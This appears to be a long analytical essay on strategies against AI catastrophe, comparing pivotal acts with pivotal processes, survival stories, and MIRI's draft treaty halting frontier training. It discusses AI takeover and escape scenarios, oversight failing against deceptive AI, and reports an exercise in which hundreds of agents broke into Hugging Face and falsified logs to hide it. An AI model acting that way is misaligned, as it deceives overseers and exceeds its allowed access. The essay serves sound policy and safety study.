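Wei Dai worried that a small team working quickly and in secret couldn't check its work properly. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks such a team would start doing harm much earlier, as soon as it decided to act alone. In two forum posts from 2022, he agreed that humanity needs a large change of course to escape the danger from AGI, but denied that a single actor has to bring it about.

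### The trouble with planning to act alone

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) criticises one kind of pivotal act, in which the first developers of a safe AGI use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He had heard dozens of people defend this idea by arguing that any project left running would probably eventually build an unsafe AGI and cause human extinction.

Critch agrees that AGI is this dangerous and that somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, but disagrees that the first developers have to do it. Companies will probably build other surprising systems before AGI, and they can demonstrate these to influential people who hadn't believed AI could do such things. Some of those people could then help regulate AI, so no company would have to stop the others by force at the last minute.

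He also expects the plan to cause trouble for years before anyone carries it out. The project has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other organisations won't want to work with them. As the project grows, its staff know each other less well and begin to suspect colleagues of disloyalty. Some of them leave, and rival companies learn of the plan. Employees of those companies may fear for their own safety as well as their computers, so they race harder and take more risks. If the project does acquire a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

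The project could try to hide its intentions, and MIRI's list of conditions for success included tight secrecy. But then outsiders couldn't check whether its AGI was safe, and rivals who discovered the plan would probably be more alarmed than if they had always known about it.

Critch thinks humanity should develop targeted ways to destroy hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. People could use them against an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was developing AGI recklessly. But he doesn't want AGI companies to be the ones planning to build and use them.

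### Pivotal processes

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguishes an outcome from the way people achieve it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the devices or installing them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough to make the world safe, but he doesn't claim that it would be.

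He considers a pivotal process safer because it can change the world piece by piece. It may also be more practical, because no company would have to alarm others by trying to change the world on its own, or recruit people willing to do that. He admits that coordinating many actors is usually harder, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky argued that no AGI could be both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building AGI. He therefore thinks developers will have to align a system that could be very dangerous. Critch takes the same point as a reason not to rely on any one actor or system to do the whole job.

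Yudkowsky posted a hostile reply below the post, asking who would run the pulse devices, how those people would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said Critch's version sounded less scary than burning all GPUs only because it was vague. Other readers doubted that the immune system would work. It would have to analyse an enormous amount of data and receive frequent updates, so a superhuman AI could probably hack it. Somebody would also have to decide whether to fire if devices controlled from the United States detected a rogue AI in China.

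These are good objections to the immune system, but most would apply just as much if one company built it, so they don't show that a single actor would do better. But they do establish that sharing the work won't remove the need for force, because the participants will eventually have to deal with a country or company that refuses to take part.

### Kulveit's objection to the concept

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, would rather drop the term "pivotal act". He thinks it draws an artificial line through the range of things people could do and encourages them to look for heroic ones. Asking which single act would solve AI risk replaces a messy, ambiguous problem with a tidier one. People can then brainstorm about ideas such as swarms of tiny robots, but Kulveit suspects that the tidier problem is harder than the original.

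Kulveit compares AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. But engineers mostly make power stations safe by intervening in many places and adding layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. He also expects ordinary incentives to create some pressure towards safety, for example if aligned systems turn out to perform better, though he doesn't say this would be enough.

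Bensinger replied that this rule is very general and that AGI, as a new kind of event, might be an exception, in which case people who rely on the rule will die. He thinks the tidy problem only looks harder because a concrete plan makes the difficulties visible, whereas people can stay optimistic about a vague plan indefinitely.

The power station comparison is also imperfect because a station's operators can inspect and improve every part of it, while even the best safety engineer at one AI company has no control over the others. Careful work at one company won't protect anyone from a careless one. So Kulveit's layers have to include something that works on people who don't want to take precautions.

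### Many smaller uses of AI

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), in contrast, describes three ways aligned AI could reduce the danger from unaligned AI without any decisive act. Aligned systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems had already fixed most of the world's insecure computers, an unaligned AI would have fewer to take over.

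Christiano expects this to work mainly because he thinks AI will improve gradually. By the time an AI can build weapons that overpower humanity, somewhat weaker systems will already have changed research a great deal, unless they have killed people in less exotic ways. He also expects people to be able to check much of what these systems propose, because in most fields verifying an answer is far easier than finding it.

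He thinks people who favour pivotal acts underestimate the political problems as well. A company powerful enough to destroy everyone's chips would also be powerful enough to dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence, and he expects them to respond strongly. Preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence that politics will fail, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

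But Christiano isn't very optimistic about politics either. He agrees that stopping people from building powerful AI would take a kind of international cooperation that has often failed in easier cases. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge of this size, and Covid made him less confident that it would.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. In a November 2026 interview, he says that AI progress seems to have roughly doubled in speed over the past 6 to 12 months (quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Yet he doesn't think any single approach to alignment now has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to the summary of the same interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel,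 2026). He hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the rapid progress itself. This plan still has many small steps, but people would have much less time to check each one than he expected in 2022.

### Does a pivotal act have to be unilateral?

Under the definition, a coalition or a state could perform the act, as could a single company. One participant in a later forum discussion argued that even an ordinary international moratorium would count as a pivotal act if it lasted long enough to make a difference. Another replied that if the coalition used overwhelming technology to enforce its decision, it would still take nearly everyone with any influence by surprise, leading to chaos and conflict. On this view, what matters is how many people agreed beforehand.

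Critch's objections are somewhat weaker when applied to a coalition of governments. States already have armies and police, and a public decision to disable dangerous hardware would alarm other people less than a company's secret plan would. But any nuclear powers outside the coalition might have the same reason for fear as the rival companies in Critch's argument.

Another reply is that the people who would share the work may never agree to do it. One commenter on Critch's first post pointed out that people who talk about pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which most organisations aren't worried about extinction. In that world, telling someone to leave the job to the United Nations is useless if they can't persuade it to care. Critch had called the argument for pivotal acts a fallacy, but the commenter thought its defenders were just more pessimistic about persuading anyone. This seems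 right, because Critch shows only that outsiders could help, and whether they will is an empirical question.

Even willing institutions may be too slow. Yudkowsky has said that in the best case there might be three months to two years in which only a few actors have AGI. He thinks that using AI to improve public debate, for example, would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. A safe project that spends its time on defence could also fall behind reckless ones that don't.

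One participant in the discussion with Kulveit thought he could be right that no single all-or-nothing act is needed. But many plans that sound helpful wouldn't end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. For example, better tests, safety training for staff and published safety policies might all make responsible companies safer while leaving an irresponsible one free to continue.

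Another commenter described the choice as a trade-off between technology and political power. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who ruled the world would need no advanced technology. Neither is realistic, so any workable plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this framing.

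### Five tests

A pivotal process is a deliberate and fairly fast form of organic stabilisation. Other forms, such as growing wealth, could take centuries. The table compares organic stabilisation with decisive intervention by a single project or coalition.

| | Organic stabilisation | Decisive intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed | Usually years or decades | Perhaps days or months once the technology works |
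| Who must cooperate | Enough states and companies to cover every dangerous project | One project or coalition |
| If the plan is wrong | People can often correct one measure while others still work | One mistake may affect the whole world |
| Who holds power afterwards | Many institutions, much as before | Whoever controls the technology |
| What it assumes about AI | Progress is slow enough for institutions to respond | Somebody can align a very powerful system before others build a dangerous one |

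American politics shows how slow the first route can be. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. After the 2026 elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them supported a law, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Smaller measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, could pass sooner.

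Companies can move faster than Congress, but competition limits how far they go. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Astra's testers later told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company's safety framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without them.

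The number of governments that need to cooperate on AI may be small. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15, so these two governments could in principle regulate most of it. Full cooperation is also more likely with fewer governments. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all do is 81 per cent with two governments and 35 per cent with ten.

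Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a process with many actors. It would start with independent reviewers inside AI companies, then move to safety standards agreed across the industry in democratic countries, and finally to global agreements. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed that the industry should slow down, but casts doubt on whether commercial rivals will hold back while there is so much money to be made. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of falling behind China.

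Mistakes are often easier to contain and correct in a process with many actors than after one decisive act. A law that turns out badly in one country needn't spread to others, and people can usually repeal it. If the people running a single project wrongly believe their superintelligence is aligned, they may get no second chance. But a process with many actors can also fail everywhere at once if all the companies rely on the same alignment technique and it has a hidden flaw.

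Decisive intervention concentrates power almost by definition, as Christiano argued. Organic stabilisation leaves more power with the companies and governments that already hold it, which isn't obviously safe either, because their rivalry created the danger. The operators of a shared immune system would also gain considerable power.

Organic stabilisation fails if AI improves faster than institutions can respond. Decisive intervention requires someone to align a powerful enough system in time, and MIRI's leaders now expect that nobody will. Both approaches can fail together, because very rapid AI progress would leave less time for both alignment research and politics.

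### Six months ahead

Suppose five projects are trying to build superintelligence. One is six months away and the other four are a year away. A situation like this could arise soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a transcript of public lectures from November, Christiano warns of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk even in the next 6 to 12 months. By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and nobody could stop them. He thinks the chance would be something like 50 per cent if developers went as fast as they could. In the interview with Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a chance of a takeover in that time that was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He stresses that numbers like these are subjective.

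Under the decisive plan, the leader has six months to align its system and choose an act. Once the system is ready, the leader has another six months before the other four catch up. Every week it spends checking the system leaves one less week for the act. It also has to keep the plan secret or accept that the others will speed up when they hear of it.

Under the distributed plan, the leader uses the AI it already has for alignment research and security, and shares the results with the other projects. It also shows governments what its systems can do. Governments send in inspectors and require companies to protect their models. The leader offers to hold back at the six-month mark if the other projects accept the same limits. Finishing a new treaty in that time would be very hard, and so would passing an American law that the president opposed.

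To compare the plans, suppose that each project has an independent 20 per cent chance of building a system that takes over. If nobody does anything, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Now suppose the leader tries the decisive act and, provided its own system is safe, has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the other four. If it fails, they carry on and create a 59 per cent chance of disaster between them. The total risk is

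0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.34

or about 34 per cent. The distributed plan does better if it cuts every project's risk from 20 per cent to less than about 8. At 5 per cent each, the total would be 23 per cent. But if four projects get down to 5 per cent and the last ignores everyone and stays at 20, the total is 35 per cent, slightly worse than under the decisive plan. One careless project is enough to cancel the advantage.

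The decisive plan is just as sensitive to its assumptions. The leader may have to build a more powerful AI than it otherwise would in order to stop every rival, and it will be in a hurry. If this doubles the leader's own risk to 40 per cent, the plan's total risk rises to 51 per cent. The distributed plan then only has to bring each project's risk down to about 13 per cent to do as well.

Theft could ruin either plan. If another project steals the leader's finished system, the leader loses its six-month lead and no longer has time for a decisive act. It can't safely hold back either, because a less careful project now has the same system. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz agrees that theft could matter a great deal, but thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up without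 it, even during a long pause. If he is right, the leader can use more of its lead for safety work than it may think.

The distributed plan looks much better with more time, and experts disagree about how much there is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Someone who agrees with Erdil has good reason to rely on institutions. On Kokotajlo's view, institutions may be too slow, but a company planning a decisive act would have just as little time to align its AI. In the example, neither plan gets the risk below 20 per cent, which is a strong reason to try to get more than a year.

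### Other ways to survive

Humanity might also survive without either plan. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false. The paper divides the ways this could happen into four "survival stories" and finds serious difficulties with each.

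| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI | AI may be able to improve itself, and millions of AIs at the human level might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing, while everyone bears the risk |
| Alignment | Powerful AIs have no wish to destroy humanity | AIs and people may compete for resources and control |
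| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | Small chances of failure build up over thousands of years |

A technical plateau would save humanity without anyone trying to bring it about. AIs might also be indifferent to people and leave for space, although developers would then probably go back to work on AIs they could exploit. Cappelen and colleagues also mention stranger cases, in which several misaligned AIs hold each other in check or people escape to planets where AI systems break down.

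Decisive intervention combines two of these stories, because it needs alignment to succeed for one system, which then imposes something like a plateau on everyone else. A pivotal process could include a ban, shared alignment research and better oversight, so that humanity survives if any one of them works.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, and calculate the probability of doom as the chance that all of them fail. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ are the chances that each layer works, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

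P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

They work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
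| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks doom is 6,561 times less likely than the pessimist does. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to survival, which the optimist thinks is about three times more likely. Someone who gives each layer a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working should put doom between 32 and 81 per cent, although the paper gives the lower figure as 24.

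They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. To get the risk down to 5 per cent, even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance has to think that alignment or oversight is at least 75 per cent likely to work if both plateaus fail. This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger, but the table mostly shows how much the answer depends on the numbers people put in.

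"Doom" here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives. Ord might well count such a world as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, so his estimates aren't directly comparable with these.

The formula is easy to misuse because people can forget that each probability in it assumes the earlier layers have failed. If AIs turn out to be very good at deceiving people, for example, alignment and oversight may both fail for that reason. If four layers each have a 50 per cent chance of working but always work or fail together, the chance of doom is 50 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent if the layers are independent.

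The formula does help in judging whether partial improvements add up. If all four chances start at 50 per cent, raising each to 60 lowers the probability of doom from 6.25 to about 2.6 per cent, while raising just one to 90 lowers it to 1.25 per cent. Small improvements can therefore achieve a lot together, as Kulveit expects, but a single very large one can achieve more.

Improving one layer may also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban, as well as try to prevent them. They also think near-accidents might be enough, so a company could have some of the same effect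 by publishing what its safety system had stopped.

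## Halting dangerous AI development by agreement

A ban on dangerous AI research needs governments that want it and can enforce it. MIRI, which no longer expects an aligned AGI to end the danger, proposes working on these separately. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its governance team wants countries to first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Countries would use it to impose a "halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI, once enough of them agreed it was needed.

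The reason for this order is political. A government that doesn't expect AI to escape human control may still have reasons to help build the switch, such as keeping AI away from terrorists or slowing an arms race. MIRI also thinks it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology.

The ability to halt AI development only helps if somebody uses it in time. MIRI describes a scenario in which an AI accident frightens governments into a pause of months or years, which they use to prepare a much longer moratorium. But such an accident may never happen, or it may itself be the catastrophe. Developers also can't reliably predict what a system will be able to do before they train it, and once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. It is therefore best to halt early,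 but that is also when the fewest people are convinced of the danger.

No country can halt dangerous AI development alone for long. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, someone would probably catch up in a couple of years.

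### What the draft agreement would restrict

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium based on limiting the computing power used to train AI. MIRI's later draft agreement works out such limits in detail. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
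| --- | --- |
| Under 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits were strict even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took three times as much computing power as the upper limit allows, and between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded it. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much.

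The draft would also require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be impractical to train a banned model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

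Finally, governments would prohibit or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, lets developers spread training across scattered computers, or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but says without these limits, AI would keep improving through better algorithms.

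### Checking compliance

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Existing chips are harder to find. In the draft's commentary, MIRI says that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. It is unsure whether they could locate those with 1,000, and expects real difficulty below 100. Governments would therefore also need sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum.

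At the declared sites, inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check whether the operators had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, which let people use a trained model but make it very hard to train a large one. To monitor research, inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they went to work, and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

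The United States and China would run all this through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. The council must approve any inspection of a suspected site, after which the country has 24 hours to admit inspectors. But the council acts only by consensus, so as drafted, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of themselves. Each would then have to rely on its own spies to catch the other, and MIRI expects both to run independent verification.

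### What happens to violators

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions, though only by consensus.

The draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort without the council's prior approval. These range from sabotaging a project's computers to bombing its data centres. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, stop once the threat had ended, and accept a review by the council. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

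The precedents MIRI cites for using force include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The threat of force is much less credible against the United States and China, which do have them and whose compliance matters most. MIRI also admits that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mentions stronger options, such as devices that let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips, but leaves them out of its draft agreement.

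### Phasing it in, and what it would cost

MIRI accepts that no government is ready to sign this. It sketches one possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
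4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

MIRI is fairly open about the drawbacks. People would miss out on the benefits more capable AI could have brought, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might leak military or commercial secrets. AI companies and financial markets would lose money, and governments could misuse the monitoring to oppress people.

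MIRI replies to the last point that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is an odd comparison for MIRI to make, since it doesn't expect the first superintelligence to be aligned. The better argument on its own assumptions is that some risk of tyranny is preferable to a high risk of extinction.

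### The three other courses

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares the halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The ratings are MIRI's own.

| Course | End state | Is it stable on its own? | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Careful development resumes once people know how to do it safely | No, the halt must hold until then | Low | Low |
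| US national project | The United States controls AI development worldwide | Only if its superintelligence is aligned | High | High |
| Light regulation | No agreed end state | No | High | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Rival powers keep each other's AI weak | Only while each can detect and stop the other in time | Medium | High |

**The US national project** resembles MIRI's own former plan, but with a government racing its rivals instead of a small, cautious team. The government would build superintelligence first and use it to stop every competing project. China might overtake the US or start a war to stop the project, and the superintelligence might not be strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. MIRI argues that even an American victory wouldn't last, because the AI systems would eventually end up with the power. That follows if alignment fails, but if alignment succeeded, the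 arrangement could be very stable, and the worry would be how the winners used their power.

Light regulation leaves the main decisions to companies, as in the United States today. MIRI doubts that governments will tolerate this once AI can design new weapons. It considers three ways such a world might become stable: one country comes to dominate, defensive technology protects everyone, or the great powers agree to develop AI slowly under mutual inspection. It thinks all three would work only if alignment is fairly easy. Relying on defence also requires defenders to win in every important field, including biology.

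Under threats of sabotage, each great power holds back because it expects the others to wreck any project that goes too far. This works only if they can discover and stop a project before its owner finishes it. Each project's security has to keep out terrorists but still let in foreign spies. Sabotage may also stop working as each side learns to defend itself. Inspections and smaller data centres would help, but they would make the arrangement more like an off switch. Fear of sabotage also wouldn't stop two countries that trusted each other from both building misaligned AI for profit.

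The comparison depends heavily on MIRI's belief that alignment is very hard. The comparison also assumes the halt is already in force, so someone choosing which course to support has to allow for the chance that governments never agree to a halt, or agree to a weak version that fails.

### What *A Narrow Path* means by stability

*A Narrow Path* likewise treats a halt as the start of a longer sequence. The stability phase follows the 20-year safety phase and has to make the controls last. In the flourishing phase, scientists learn to measure intelligence properly and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can build transformative AI that stays under human control.

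Stability here means that the system for overseeing AI doesn't collapse. A world with excellent AI oversight but no protection against engineered pandemics would count as stable, and so would one where nobody had yet made any progress on alignment. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*, which applies the plan's principles in a later campaign, criticises other plans for addressing only part of the problem, and for doing so secretively, slowly and undemocratically.

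### A halt gets harder to maintain

During a halt, people gradually get better at building superintelligence but still don't know how to do it safely. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the agreement starts would take 10²² a little over four years later. The 16 unmonitored chips that would have needed two years to train it at the start could then do so in a week. Christiano said in November 2026 that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. If that applies to algorithms too, the same drop would take about two years.

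This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.1, the same hundredfold fall would take 48 years. Discoveries may also become rarer as researchers use up the easier ideas. But progress comes in jumps, and MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power about sevenfold by itself. An entirely different kind of AI might need few chips from the start, and MIRI admits that its agreement would fail in that case.

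The council could respond by lowering the limits. The head of its technical body can do so immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both superpowers approve it. Lower limits would also require monitoring smaller computers. If nothing slowed the trend, ordinary consumer machines would eventually be dangerous. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try.

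Delay causes a similar problem. MIRI warned that monitoring would become harder, or even impossible, if governments let AI improve much further before agreeing to a halt. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. Since then, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A treaty signed now would probably need controls on running AI as well as training it.

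### The temptation to cheat

MIRI calls the incentive to cheat an illusion, since everyone loses if anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence. This is true for a government nearly certain that such a system would kill everyone. But MIRI also argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make countries join. A leader who accepts that figure may see a 90 per cent chance of surviving and possibly dominating the world, and may suspect that rivals see it the same way. The agreement has to deter such leaders through detection and punishment.

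Detection would have to be very good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes another proposed deal, in which auditors would assure the United States and China that at least 98.5 per cent of each other's chips were at monitored sites. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s, as many as 15,000 could be elsewhere. Together, those could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. Intelligence agencies could probably find a single site of that size, so a country that cheated would have to scatter the chips. The ban on research into distributed training would then be very important.

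MIRI acknowledges that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting an agreement that a secret project could be breaking and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

### How a halt could end

Suppose that in each year of a halt there is a 4 per cent chance that researchers learn to build superintelligence safely, and a 2 per cent chance that the agreement collapses. Researchers would then succeed before the agreement collapses about two times in three. Doubling the pace of research or halving the risk of collapse would raise this to four times in five. If researchers never succeed, the agreement eventually collapses and the danger returns.

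*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests several uses for the time a halt would provide. Countries could set up a single international project, like the physics laboratory CERN, to develop advanced AI slowly under close supervision. Researchers could look for kinds of AI that are easier to make safe, improve human intelligence or try to emulate human brains. Societies could prepare for unemployment and new weapons. Governments could also permit more kinds of AI as they came to understand them.

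The draft has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the restrictions when alignment researchers have been solving related problems successfully for years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. By then, a cautious, globally monitored project should also exist to do the work. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

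These conditions are sensible but vague. Researchers would build most of their track record on systems much weaker than superintelligence, and a method that works on those might fail on a more capable system. The supervised project could narrow that gap by building stronger systems in small steps, but each step would carry some of the risk that the halt was supposed to prevent. The United States and China would also have to agree to relax the limits, and either could refuse.

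Some people think a short pause would be enough, because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. MIRI replies that early systems may be untrustworthy or not capable enough to solve the problem, and that making them more capable also makes them more dangerous. MIRI accepts that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but it wants an agreement that can last for decades in case the problem takes that long to solve.

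### How far away governments are

Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two countries then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two countries also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

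According to the American treasury secretary, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence and said the ban couldn't wait until 2027.

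The unwritten promise falls short of the joint declaration in the first stage of MIRI's sequence, and the incident channel would be a small part of the second. Neither government has agreed to limit training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow.

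## Keeping risk low for good without fixing the wrong future

A halt on AI development would last only as long as the governments behind it wanted it to. Leaders die or lose elections, their successors may want something else, and nobody can easily force a great power to keep its word. Some researchers think AGI could remove these weaknesses, so that an institution or a treaty could stay the same for as long as civilisation lasts. That might keep existential risk low permanently, but the same stability would preserve a tyranny just as well.

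### How AI could hold an institution steady

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible, but that doesn't mean anyone will do it.

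MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, explains how a government that dominated the world could use this method to preserve a constitution:

1. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. For example, engineers could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
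3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs in daily use learn and change, it restarts the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has to interpret the American constitution. Human founders can leave behind only words, which later generations reinterpret, whereas an AI is a file of numbers that can be copied exactly.

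An institution can repair damaged files if it keeps several copies. Suppose it keeps 11, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being damaged in any year, and at the end of each year it corrects any damaged copies to match the majority. It loses the original only if at least six are damaged in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that happening over a trillion years is about 1 in 2,000.

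Two countries could bind each other in a similar way. Both would design their military and police AIs to obey a treaty, and each would check that the other had done so. Inspectors would have to tell what goals an AI has by examining its neural network, which nobody can yet do reliably. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, and that both sides might want such a treaty because it would spare them the losses of a conflict. But the treaty couldn't secure the first halt on dangerous AI, because enforcing it requires aligned AGI, which researchers would use the halt to develop.

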